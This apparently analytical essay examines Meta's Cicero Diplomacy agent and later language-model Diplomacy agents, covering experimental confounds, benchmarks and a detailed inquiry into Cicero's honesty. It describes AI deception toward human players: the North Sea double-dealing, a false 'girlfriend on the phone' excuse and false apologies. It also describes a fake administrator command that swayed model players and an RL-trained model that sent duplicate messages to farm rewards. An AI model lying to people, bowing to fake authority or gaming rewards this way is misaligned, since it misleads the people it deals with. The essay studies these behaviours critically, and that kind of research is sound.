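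Experts had judged that intents improved the messages, so a test in which intents have no visible effect cannot be used to distinguish good negotiation from bad.

The imitation agents had learned from human games that friendly messages go with friendly moves, and they treated the messages as a cause of the moves rather than a sign of them. The same mistake let Russia redirect an English army with false thanks. A person would probably notice if a talkative neighbor kept attacking or sent messages that made no sense.

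The comparison between silence and speech is confounded because silencing Cicero removes its proposals, answers and warnings along with the friendly chatter that imitation agents respond to. The 18.3 points lost through silence include all of these effects. Sending four times as many messages raised Cicero's score by another 18.4 points without any improvement in its planning or dialogue model, which suggests that the quantity of messages alone can have just as large an effect.

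When agents send different numbers of messages, it is also harder to tell how their other differences affect their scores. If a new filter blocks a fifth of an agent's messages and the agent's score drops by three points, the filter may have blocked useful messages, or the agent may have done worse because it sent fewer. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to hold the number of messages constant.

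Extra messages had much less effect on Ciceros. Against six of them, sending four times as many messages raised a lone Cicero's score by 1.4 points, which is about the margin of error, and a lone imitation agent's by 0.3 points. Against opponents that only imitate, more messages had raised the imitation agent's score by two thirds. Friendly messages can change the anchor policy that a Cicero starts from, but its planner still checks whether cooperation is worthwhile.

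### From programs to people

People notice contradictions that imitation agents miss, hold grudges that Cicero does not, and may make mistakes that neither program makes. The scores can therefore indicate which parts of Cicero are likely to matter, but they don't measure how much each one matters in a game with people.

The version of Cicero that sent more messages averaged 50.4% against imitation agents and 15.7% against Ciceros. Bakhtin and colleagues report in the main paper that Cicero averaged 25.8% against people in the league. (The planner with human-only values also scored 25.8% against imitation agents, by coincidence.) The people in the league were evidently much harder to beat than imitation agents but easier to beat than copies of Cicero.

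This allows a rough guess at how the imitation agent that sends more messages would do against people. Cicero's league score lies about three tenths of the way from its score against Ciceros to its score against imitation agents. If the same were true of the imitation agent, it would average about 10% against people, and planning and self-play would account for roughly 15 of Cicero's 25.8 points. The guess assumes that playing against people would shift both agents' scores in the same proportion, and there is no particular reason to expect that. People might cooperate with a friendly imitation agent or quickly learn to manipulate it.

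Comparing agents by their results against six copies of one opponent can also mislead, because an agent may exploit that opponent and do less well against others. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore evaluated Diplodocus against a mixed pool of programs.

Scores in the pool predicted scores with people fairly well. DORA and both versions of Diplodocus averaged within three points of their pool scores. BRBot, the exception, scored five points higher with people than in the pool, and Diplodocus-High's lead over it fell from ten points to four. Chance could explain that change, because the margins of error in the human games are wide. Still, the comparison suggests that simulations can rank agents roughly correctly even when they get the size of a gap wrong.

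These were no-press games, so the programs did not have to react to messages. Simulated opponents are probably a worse substitute for people when the agents can talk, because the imitation agents reacted wrongly to messages. The evidence for planning is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular effect of dialogue. Cicero's planner beat imitation with and without messages, whether or not its opponents planned.

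In the no-press tests by Gray and colleagues, two experts scored far lower against SearchBot than against the imitation policy it was built on. This is direct evidence that search helps against people, although it comes from only two players and a game without negotiation.

### The missing experiment

No agent that only imitated people and no silent version of Cicero played in the league, so nobody knows how either would have done there. The no-press tournament also had no agent that only imitated people. Emily Dinan, writing from the MetaAI_Official account, said that neither a silent agent nor one without intents was tried on people because players would probably refuse to cooperate with such an agent and soon recognize it as an AI.

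That was a reasonable concern for the players, but it also assumes part of the answer. If people refused to work with an agent whose messages did not match its plans, their refusal would show how much the intents contributed. The imitation agent does use intents, so its messages could still be coherent, and its main weakness would probably be poor orders. The concern about detection is more serious, because people who identify an AI may attack it for that reason alone. The test would then measure both how well each agent played and how well it passed as human.

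Later research has only partly separated the effects of imitation and planning. The closest attempt in games with people is an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which Cicero suggested moves and messages to players. But players could ignore or rewrite the suggestions, so the experiment measured how useful Cicero was as an adviser.

Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games with Cicero limited to messages about moves, too few to settle the question. Cicero had won about 83% of their earlier games. At that rate it would win about eight of ten games on average, and at 60% it would win six. A difference of two wins could easily be chance, so the test could detect only a large effect.

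A more informative experiment would put one agent in each game with six people, as in the no-press tournament. The organizers would tell players that one participant was an AI but not which one, and would assign the agent and its power at random. Four versions of Cicero would be enough to separate orders from talk:

| | Messages with proposals | Friendly messages without proposals |
|---|---|---|
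| **Orders from the planner** | Full Cicero | Planner that makes small talk |
| **Orders from imitation** | Imitation agent | Imitation agent that makes small talk |

All four versions would follow the same schedule and send about the same number of messages, which would remove the confound from the simulated games. Small talk is a better comparison than silence, because players often take silence as a sign of an attack. The organizers would also ask players which participant they thought was the AI, to check whether one version did worse mainly because people recognized it.

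The number of games depends on how small a difference the experiment needs to detect. Individual scores vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 25 points for Cicero. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two agents, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each agent would need to play about this many games:

| True difference in average score | Games per agent |
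|---|---|
| 15 points | 45 |
| 10 points | 100 |
| 6 points | 270 |

An experiment the size of the no-press tournament would have 50 games for each of four agents. Orders would be planned in 100 games and imitated in the other 100, and the two kinds of messages would be split the same way. Comparing the halves could detect an effect of about ten points from either orders or messages. If the rough guess of 15 points for planning and self-play is close, the experiment would probably be large enough to show that they matter.

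The experiment would be too small to show whether planning and talking reinforce each other, unless proposals helped the planner about 20 points more than they helped the imitation agent.

Measuring the effect of self-play separately would take far more work, because it would require a fifth version with a value function trained only on human games. In the simulations, self-play added about six points. If the effect is similar with people, measuring it would take about 270 games each for the full Cicero and the fifth version. League games lasted a little under two hours and involved six people, so these 540 games would take close to 6,000 hours of human play, compared with a little over 200 hours for the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organized.

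## Language-model agents that play without Cicero's planner

Cicero needed a planner because its imitation models could predict a move or write a message but could not judge whether the move was good. General language models have since become much larger, and developers also train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to good results. Many now reason in writing before they answer, so such a model might plan its moves in words. A planner could also run only during training, so that the model learns to produce good moves without searching during a game. Researchers have tried both approaches since 2025, but only in games played entirely by programs.

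### Playing from a written description

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (August 2025) presents software that lets a language model play full-press Diplomacy without special training. The main difficulty was describing the board to the model. In Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, one developer recalls that the models couldn't handle the raw game data and did better when the software presented it as a story.

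The software describes the surroundings of each unit. For an Italian army in Venice, it lists the neighboring territories and who holds them, the nearest foreign units, the nearest supply centers that Italy doesn't control and the route to each. It also lists the legal moves. Each turn then has four steps:

1. The model exchanges private or public messages with the other players. The benchmark games had three rounds of messages per turn.
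2. It writes a private summary of the talks, including which moves it agreed to and whether it intends to make them. It also updates its goals and rates its relationship with each player, from enemy to ally.
3. It reads the board description, its goals, its ratings and its recent diary entries, reasons in writing and lists its orders.
4. If an order is invalid or the model takes longer than 30 seconds, the software asks again and then has the unit hold.

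Cicero's planner chose orders before each message, and filters checked that the message fit them. These agents talk first and choose their orders afterward, and nothing checks whether the two match. Cicero's search also used the rules of the game to calculate the positions that thousands of combinations of orders would lead to. These agents' software doesn't do this, so the language model has to predict the result in its written reasoning. This is error-prone, and the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

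### How the models scored

In the benchmark, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Games could run until 1925. The score adds the years survived since 1900 (a winner is credited with all 25), the final number of supply centers and, for a winner, the years left to play. Surviving to 1925 with six centers gives 31 points, and winning in 1915 with 18 centers gives 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

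| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, although the top models' margins of error overlap. The scores can't be compared with Cicero's, because the scale is different and the opponents were small models with no training in the game. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do.

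Instructions made a large difference. With basic instructions, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were holds, which rarely achieve anything. The researchers rewrote the instructions three times, and in the last version they described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards." Holds fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the new instructions and three out of ten with the old ones. A few sentences of general advice evidently made up for much of what the small models lacked, at least against weak opponents. Constant attacking would probably work less well against a planner that could exploit exposed positions.

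Negotiation may have hurt the performance of o3, the strongest model. Its lead over Kimi-K2 was 3.1 points without negotiation but only 0.65 with it. The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from allies. However, the reported p-values imply that the drop in the lead is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Promises and pressure

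The researchers also tracked the promises that four models made as France, using eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in the messages, and another judged whether the next orders kept them. These are the shares of promises broken:

| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
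| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |

The last two totals follow from each model's mix of promises. According to the researchers, the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a valid order that matches the ally's actual move. The judge counted failures to act as broken promises, so some of these cases may be mistakes. In a check on 50 messages, different runs of the judge agreed only 84% of the time.

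The benchmark gives little support for a general link between betrayal and success. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises of the four models and Kimi-K2 the most, but their scores were nearly the same. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), an article about early games among leading models, suggests such a link in its subtitle, which credits the best performers with learning to "lie, deceive, and betray."

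In one game, o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople from Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed to give up this home center, although it could have defended its position. Russia took it, moved on to Ankara and eliminated Turkey in 1905. Near the end, Kimi-K2 agreed to disband a unit in return for "an honourable exit." Cicero, by contrast, turned down a similar demand to leave Kiel and Holland. The researchers picked the Kimi-K2 game as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often language models give in this way.

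A controlled experiment points to the same weakness. The researchers set up a position in which all six other powers, played by Mistral-Small, considered Turkey an enemy, and had Turkey try to win them over in a single turn. They tested six methods, with 20 trials of each for each of three models playing Turkey. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies. The fake command resembles the false thanks that redirected an English army when Cicero's imitation model played without a planner. But success meant only that a player rated Turkey less hostile, and the experiment did not measure whether the player's orders changed.

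### DipLLM: using the planner as a teacher

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) kept the planner in *DipLLM* but used it mainly to prepare training data. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, to play no-press Diplomacy. The model reads the board as text and chooses an order for one unit at a time from a list, taking into account the orders already chosen. It learned to match the results of a search, unlike DipNet, which also wrote its orders one by one but learned to match human choices.

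The training target is a version of the piKL policy. It gives a complete set of orders a the probability

π*(a) ∝ exp(Q(a) + β·log τ(a)),

where Q(a) is the expected value of the orders and τ is DipNet's imitation policy. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, determines how much value can outweigh human habit, as λ does in piKL.

To turn this into decisions about single units, the method adds up the weights of all the complete sets that could follow from each order. Suppose France has two armies, and the expression on the right gives these weights:

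| | Marseilles supports the move to Burgundy | Marseilles moves to Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Paris moves to Burgundy | 6 | 1 |
| Paris moves to Picardy | 1 | 2 |

The model should send the Paris army to Burgundy with probability 7/10. After that choice, it should have Marseilles support the move with probability 6/7. The two orders together then have probability 6/10, which is their share of the total weight. Xu and colleagues prove that this works for any number of units, so in principle choosing orders one by one can give the same probabilities as choosing them all together. In practice, the sums have too many terms to compute, so the training uses an approximation based on sets of orders drawn from the search.

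DipNet played games to produce the training data, while piKL ran 256 iterations per search to estimate the value of different orders. DipLLM then learned to predict the orders, with more weight on valuable ones. During a game, it can give orders directly, in 10% to 20% of the time Cicero takes per turn.

Xu and colleagues tested it in a pool of five agents, all playing without search:

| Agent | Average sum-of-squares score | Games won outright |
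|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% |

DNVI is an agent similar to DORA that started from human data. In this pool, Cicero played without dialogue or search, so the result shows that DipLLM had learned a somewhat better policy for choosing moves, not that it was better at full-press Diplomacy.

The researchers also played one DipLLM against six Ciceros that did use search, and report that DipLLM still won more than a seventh of the games. Even after training, DipLLM played better with search. In another test against six Ciceros, its score rose from 16.7% without search to 20.2% with a light search of ten simulations per decision.

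According to the DipLLM paper, DipLLM used only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. This is an estimate based on computing hardware, because the Cicero paper gives no exact figure. It also leaves out the human games used to train DipNet, the training of the value function and the text used to train Llama 3. The result is better evidence that a language model can learn from an existing planner with little data than that it can do without one.

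In further tests against six DipNets, Llama 3 scored 0.2% without training and 0.8% with training when it chose all its orders at once. When it chose orders one by one, it scored 9.9% without training and 29.4% with training. When the researchers replaced the planner's guidance in training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model scored 23.4%, about six points lower.

General-purpose language models did much worse. In a pool with three of them, DipLLM averaged 60.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are trained to reason before they answer, but in early 2025 this did not make up for a lack of training on the game. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

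### Learning from rewards in full-press games

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model, Qwen3-235B, in full-press Diplomacy without a planner. The model could send messages, keep a diary, look up legal orders and submit its choices. It received one point for each supply center it gained, minus one for each it lost, plus 0.2 points for each center above its starting number and 0.02 points for each message during movement turns.

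The training algorithm, GRPO, runs 16 games under the same conditions and compares each game's total reward with the group's average. If the average is 4 and one game earns 7, the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat that game's choices. GRPO needs no value function, and the training included no penalty for moving away from the model's original behavior.

Two training runs produced 6,400 games and cost about $30,000 in total. One run improved, but the other stalled because the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase. Some of the successful run's progress therefore came from learning to operate the software rather than from playing better Diplomacy.

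Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, which describes a model the company released, gives results for a run with almost the same settings. The model played France, which starts with three centers, against six copies of Grok-4-fast. Its average number of centers rose from 3.93 to 4.87 over 25 updates. The average reward rose by almost five points, but an extra center held for ten phases adds only about three, so the model probably also captured centers sooner, sent more messages or made fewer errors. Good Start Labs notes that these are training rewards and not a benchmark result.

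Yan and colleagues found that the reward for messages led their model to send duplicate messages, which earned points. The model also began to write duplicate diary entries, even though these earned none. In Cicero's simulated games, agents similarly did better against imitation agents just by sending more messages.

The opponents in the Good Start Labs run never changed, so the whole group could not drift toward private conventions, as copies of DORA did. But an agent trained this way learns what works against one language model, and people may respond differently to the same moves and messages.

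Yan and colleagues also turned patterns from the training games into ten pieces of advice, such as building coalitions and returning favors, and gave them to an untrained Qwen3. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper describes ten games with the advice and ten without, but its p-value of 0.006 fits 20 games in each group. With ten games in each group, the same averages and standard deviations give a p-value slightly above 0.05, so the gain is less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

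### Which tactics go with success

A reward for every message assumes that talking helps, whatever its content. Li and colleagues examined what successful people talk about, using 4,000 webDiplomacy games selected to include several experienced players. A language model labeled each message for eight tactics, and the researchers compared these with the number of supply centers a player gained that year:

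| Tactic | Correlation with centers gained |
|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 |
| Apologizing | 0.18 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 |
| Expressing personal thoughts | 0.13 |

All eight correlations are positive, partly because people who write more use more of every tactic. When the researchers adjusted for length, discussing moves and building rapport still had the strongest positive links with success, while reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts had negative links. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centers, most clearly when both held five or six.

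These results don't show that the tactics caused the gains. A player who is about to capture a center with an ally's help has more moves to discuss, and a player in trouble may need more reassurance. The tactics also predicted whether a player would gain centers with only about 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training a model to reason does not necessarily make it negotiate like a person. Li and colleagues compared three models with people and found that a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was the least human-like, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information. They attribute this to the model's focus on mathematics and programming. However, Magistral, the most human-like of the three, is also a reasoning model, and it is three times as large as the Llama model.

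### No repeat of Cicero's test with people

These agents differ in where they plan and in whether they negotiate:

| Agent | Preparation for Diplomacy | Planning during the game | Negotiates | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Human games and self-play | Search | Yes | People and programs |
| Models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* | Instructions only | Written reasoning | Yes | Language models |
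| DipLLM | Orders valued by search | None, or a light search | No | Programs |
| Qwen3 trained by Yan and colleagues | Rewards from games | Written reasoning | Yes | Language models |

Nobody appears to have tested a newer language-model agent in games against people, as Cicero was, or to have published a full-press match between such an agent and Cicero. *Democratizing Diplomacy* leaves games against people to future work, and the later experiments with human players used Cicero. The Diplomacy examples in Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection of surprising AI behavior still came from Diplodocus and Cicero.

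DipLLM shows that a language model can be trained to choose moves with much of a planner's skill. Cicero's planner also predicted how each player would respond to a conversation and helped reject messages that would hurt its position. No experiment has tested whether a language model can do these things as well through written reasoning when it plays against people, who can recognize a bad deal and remember a broken promise.

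A repeat would also be harder to run in secret, because players today might suspect a machine from the start. Cicero's opponents in 2022 had little reason to expect fluent messages from one.

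## How honest Cicero was

Players in the 2022 league had to judge Cicero's promises without knowing that a program wrote them. According to Meta's researchers, the players could mostly trust what it told them. Another group of researchers read the game transcripts and called Cicero an expert liar. The two groups disagree about both what happened in the games and what counts as a lie.

### What counts as dishonest

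Diplomacy players can mislead each other in several ways, and each takes different evidence to establish:

| Term | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A message does not match the facts | The facts |
| Broken promise | A player does not submit the promised orders | The submitted orders |
| Lie | A player says something false, or promises something they do not plan to do, in order to be believed | The player's plan when writing the message |
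| Withholding | A player leaves out something the recipient would want to know | The player's plan and all their messages to the recipient |
| Deception | A player causes false beliefs in order to gain an advantage | The effect of the messages and the reason for choosing them |

A player who promises peace and then attacks has broken a promise but has not necessarily lied, because the plan may have changed after the promise. A player can also deceive without saying anything false. Diplodocus could not send messages, but it won Markus Zijlstra's trust by supporting Austrian units that needed no help, and then attacked them.

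Cicero's honesty should be easier to check than a human player's, because Cicero works out a set of orders before it writes, while nobody can look up what a human was planning. If a message promises support and the planned orders contain none, the promise was false when Cicero sent it, though it could still be an accident. To call it a lie in the ordinary sense, we would also need to know that some part of the system favored the message because it would create a false belief.

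In *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that the journal Patterns published in 2024, Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of some outcome other than the truth. They do not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals, and instead ask whether people would call the same pattern of behavior deceptive in a human. By this standard, a program can deceive without planning a lie, but one false message is not enough, because the deception must be systematic.

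### Meta's claim

In the Science paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." The claim rests mainly on Cicero's design, which bases each message on the orders Cicero plans to submit at that moment. Cicero has no step for inventing a second set of orders to tell other players about, such as peaceful moves that would hide a planned attack on Belgium.

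"Helpful" needs some qualification, because when Cicero chooses what to ask of another player, it picks the plausible option that is best for itself. Noam Brown, posting as MetaAI_Official in the team's Reddit discussion, confirmed that Cicero "always tries to maximize its own score," apart from the penalty for departing from human play. Its proposals often help the recipient too, but as a side effect of ruling out those the recipient is unlikely to accept.

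Other statements from Meta went further than "largely honest." *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a forum analysis from December 2022, reports that a promotional video called Cicero "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative." It also quotes Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, who wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" because its messages match the actions it currently plans. Lewis added, "However, sometimes it changes its mind." Park and colleagues quote the first part of this statement and try to refute it, but they omit the second part, which concedes that Cicero may attack a player it has promised to leave alone.

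### Where false messages could come from

The simplest reason Cicero breaks promises is that its plans change. Because it replans after every message, it can promise Austria peace, receive an offer from Russia a minute later and decide to attack. The promise matched the plan when Cicero sent it, but Austria still believes it, and nothing in the system requires Cicero to correct it. If Cicero drafts a warning, the value filter will probably drop it, because warning Austria lowers the expected value of the attack.

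Cicero's messages can also contradict its plan, because the filter that checks for such contradictions misses some. At the estimated rate of 0.9%, about 50 of Cicero's 5,277 league messages would have contradicted its plan, or slightly more than one per game.

The filter may also have failed to block lies about surprise attacks. It rejects a message that lowers the estimated probability of Cicero's planned orders by more than 0.5 percentage points. If, after a friendly conversation, people in Cicero's position would order an attack only 0.4% of the time, even a flat denial cannot lower the probability by that much, so the filter lets it through. Cicero does sometimes choose such orders, but they need an advantage of about 1.6 points over a friendly option that people would choose 90% of the time.

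Cicero's promises about the future are even less connected to its plans. The planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and the intent contains nothing beyond the next movement turn. When Cicero promises to leave a neighbor alone for the rest of the game, it has no plan for those years that the promise could match or contradict. The dialogue model writes what a strong player might say in that position.

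The same is true of statements about anything outside the game. Cicero has no time zone, job or family, but it imitates messages written by people who do. The developers' list of blocked phrases can only catch wordings that someone thought of.

Finally, Cicero can mislead a player by not mentioning part of its plan. The value filter makes such omissions more likely, and they are the only form of misleading behavior the developers clearly intended.

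The value filter is also the only part of Cicero that could turn an accidental falsehood into something like a deliberate one. It rates messages by their effect on Cicero's expected score, not by whether they are true. If the dialogue model writes a false but reassuring message and the contradiction filter misses it, the value filter may favor it over more honest ones. The effect is probably weak, because the filter rarely acts and drops only the worst candidates.

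### The North Sea messages

Park and colleagues' main example comes from league game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany agreed that Germany would invade the North Sea, next to the English coast. Cicero then offered to support England there if anyone attacked, and England accepted. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes Cicero's next message to Germany: "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

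Cicero won the game with more than twice as many centers as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say its deception helped it win, but the final result cannot show how much the deceptive messages contributed.

They call the case premeditated deception and argue that a change of plan cannot explain it, because Cicero made its promise to England only after agreeing with Germany to attack. The order of the messages does rule out the simplest innocent account, in which Cicero makes a sincere promise and is tempted to break it later. But at least three other explanations remain:

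| Explanation | What happened inside Cicero |
|---|---|
| Two changes of plan | Cicero planned to work with Germany, switched to supporting England and then switched back |
| An accidental mismatch | Cicero never planned to support England, but the dialogue model wrote the promise anyway and the contradiction filter missed it |
| A favored falsehood | The same mismatch occurred, and the value filter preferred the promise because it made England easier to attack |

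It would be strange for a person to change plans twice in a few minutes, but Cicero makes a new plan after every message. If two options had nearly equal value, England's reply or a message from a third player could have changed which one Cicero preferred. The last message to Germany counts somewhat against this explanation, since in it Cicero treats England's mistaken belief as an advantage. But that message shows only that Cicero had no plan to support England by then, not what it planned when it made the promise.

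That message also does not prove that Cicero had reasoned about England's beliefs. The dialogue model takes all of Cicero's conversations as input, including the promise to England. It was also trained on messages from human players, who often tell an accomplice what the victim thinks when they plot against a third player.

Cicero's design also makes it easy for it to encourage both sides of a conflict. It chooses what to propose to each player separately, without checking whether the proposals fit together. It can urge Germany to attack the North Sea and discuss a quiet turn with England without changing its own orders. In this case, though, Cicero promised an order of its own, so the promise either matched its plan at that moment or did not.

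Cicero's messages alone cannot show whether it had switched to supporting England, but a record of the orders it planned before each message would. Park and colleagues' argument relies on the messages. Because Meta released Cicero's code, someone could also rerun the planner from the same position and conversation, though it might reach a different plan because its search uses random draws. Even a complete record of plans would not explain why a message that didn't match the plan passed the filters, unless the record also included the rejected candidate messages and their estimated values.

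*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later forum essay, accepts that Cicero's plan could in theory have changed between every pair of messages. But it calls this an absurd way to think about deception, since England was misled and attacked in either case. It compares two people who each agree to share a flat with someone. One has already signed a lease elsewhere and keeps up the pretense to avoid an awkward conversation. The other agrees sincerely, then gets a job in a different city and backs out. Most people judge the second person more kindly, but only if they tell their would-be flatmate promptly. If an agent's intentions last for seconds and it sends no warning when they change, its partner gets little of what a sincere promise normally provides.

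Park and colleagues write that Cicero never intended to keep its promise to England, but the messages cannot prove this. The better criticism of Meta's position is that, whatever Cicero intended, a promise that matches its plan only at the moment of sending tells the recipient little about what will happen when the turn ends.

### A demilitarized zone, a broken truce and a phone call

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. Soon afterward, it proposed to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan is enough to explain this, because the promise came first. A demilitarized zone is also meant to last, and Cicero had no plan for most of the period the promise covered. A commenter cited in *We need to talk about Cicero* suggests that such a promise may be just a phrase that successful players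 use in similar positions, not a commitment. That seems right for later years, but for the current turn the phrase should have matched Cicero's planned orders.

Park and colleagues describe another game in which Cicero, playing Austria, had a non-aggression agreement with the human player of Russia and then attacked. Asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Austria. The attack broke a promise, and the reason may again be that Cicero's plan changed. It is harder to say whether Cicero's explanation was honest. Its planner predicts what other players will do, so it may really have expected a Russian attack. But the dialogue model receives the planned orders without the reasons for them, so it had to guess the reason, and even a correct answer would have been a coincidence.

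*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes a similar problem in a filmed game. Cicero, playing Turkey, said it was moving a fleet into the Black Sea to support the human player's attack on Romania. But it was already supporting that attack from Bulgaria and had said so. The author suspects the move's real purpose was to threaten the human player, although the game ended before any attack. Cicero made the move it had announced, but the reason it gave was probably false. Players who judge each other's intentions partly by the reasons they give could therefore be misled by Cicero even when it describes its moves accurately.

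In the last case, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem more human. The statement was false, but it was not part of a plan, because Cicero's plans consist only of orders for units. The cause is clearer here than in any of the other cases. The dialogue model had learned how people explain an absence, and the list of blocked phrases did not block this reply.

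### How much a few cases can show

Park and colleagues report "numerous examples" of deception in the transcripts, but they describe a handful and give no rate. Cicero sent more than 5,000 messages in the league, so it could have sent dozens of false ones and still have been "largely honest." Even a low rate can matter a great deal if the false messages come at decisive moments, which a simple count would not show.

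Park told Courthouse News that Meta's claim seemed "very suspicious" because Cicero had ranked in the top 10%. The researchers then searched the data for examples of deception. Such a search is a good test of whether a system ever deceives people, but it doesn't reliably show how often.

Park's suspicion assumes that players need to lie to do well. Experienced players mostly disagree. Alexander Miller, one of the researchers, wrote on the MetaAI_Official account that the best players lie very rarely because it destroys trust. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, says in a remark quoted in *We need to talk about Cicero* that top players "pick their moments to be ruthless." Both descriptions fit a player who is honest in most messages and betrays others only rarely, when it matters.

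Calling Cicero unusually deceptive requires comparing it with people playing Diplomacy. In the later games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organized, Cicero broke commitments in a slightly smaller share of its messages than people did. These were different games from the earlier ones, and the program that counted broken commitments made many mistakes, but this is the closest available comparison, and it does not support the description of Cicero as an expert liar.

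### What the project's members say

The team discussed Cicero's honesty on Reddit on December 8, 2022, before Park and colleagues published their cases. Miller wrote that Cicero does not always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents." Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, added that it had lied only by accident and that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them."

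Goff's comment is useful because it suggests that the team could see Cicero's plans as it wrote its messages, which an outside reader of the transcripts cannot do. But Goff was giving a general impression of many games, not explaining the North Sea messages. The developers' own tests had also found that some messages contradicted the plan, so it is too strong to say that Cicero always meant its messages, although it had no procedure for planning a lie.

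The team made Cicero honest for mostly practical reasons. Adam Lerer, another of the researchers, said in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that they had "abandoned" deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later. The analysis raises the questions of what this means and whether the team had first tried to build a deceptive version. Lerer's reason fits a planner that looks only one turn ahead, which would count the gain from a lie but not the lost trust, and so would lie far too often. Restricting Cicero's messages to its actual plans is a crude substitute for the ability to reason about reputation.

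In Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Goff says that Cicero played better when it did not lie, and that the language model had to overcome the large amount of human lying in its training data. More truthful versions were more likely to warn a player of an upcoming attack, but Goff says they still performed better. Goff also says that Cicero "learned on its own" not to volunteer information but would usually answer a direct question honestly.

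The published tests do not confirm these gains. In simulated games, Cicero scored about the same with and without the intents and filters that tied its messages to its plans, although its opponents in those games were programs that could not resent being lied to. Cicero also did not learn discretion entirely on its own, since the developers added a filter for it. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* gives Goff's opinion less weight because Goff seems to be an unusually cooperative player, who might be inclined to see the same style in Cicero. Goff's observation that honesty works well for strong players is credible, but it is unclear whether it explains Cicero's results.

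The opposite argument, that Cicero's results prove the value of deception, is no better supported. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that because the system was optimized to win, its mix of honesty and deception must be close to optimal. But self-play training included no messages, so it could not reward useful lies. The dialogue model learned to imitate people, and the developers set the filters by hand, so no step optimized the amount of deception.

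### Silence and apologies

Zijlstra agrees with the rest of the team that Cicero generally did not lie about its moves. But in the account Dharna and colleagues published in 2026, Zijlstra remembers silences and apologies that a search for broken promises would miss. Besides going silent before a betrayal, Cicero sometimes stopped writing to an ally who had rejected its proposal and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

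Zijlstra attributes Cicero's silence to the value filter rejecting every honest message. This does not quite match the supplement to the Cicero paper, where the filter drops only three of eight candidates. The other filters may have removed the rest. The model that decided when to write may also have contributed, because it learned from people, who often go silent before an attack. The developers' rules and human habits can account for the silence. Neither the dialogue model nor the filters learned from winning or losing, although Dharna and colleagues write that Cicero "learned to exploit" the negotiation phase.

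Most Diplomacy players would consider silence a fair way to withhold information. The apology that often followed is more serious. Cicero claimed that it had missed the player's message and would otherwise have changed its orders. Both claims were probably false, since Cicero processes each message as it arrives and had chosen its orders because it preferred them. Players who accepted the excuse often kept cooperating.

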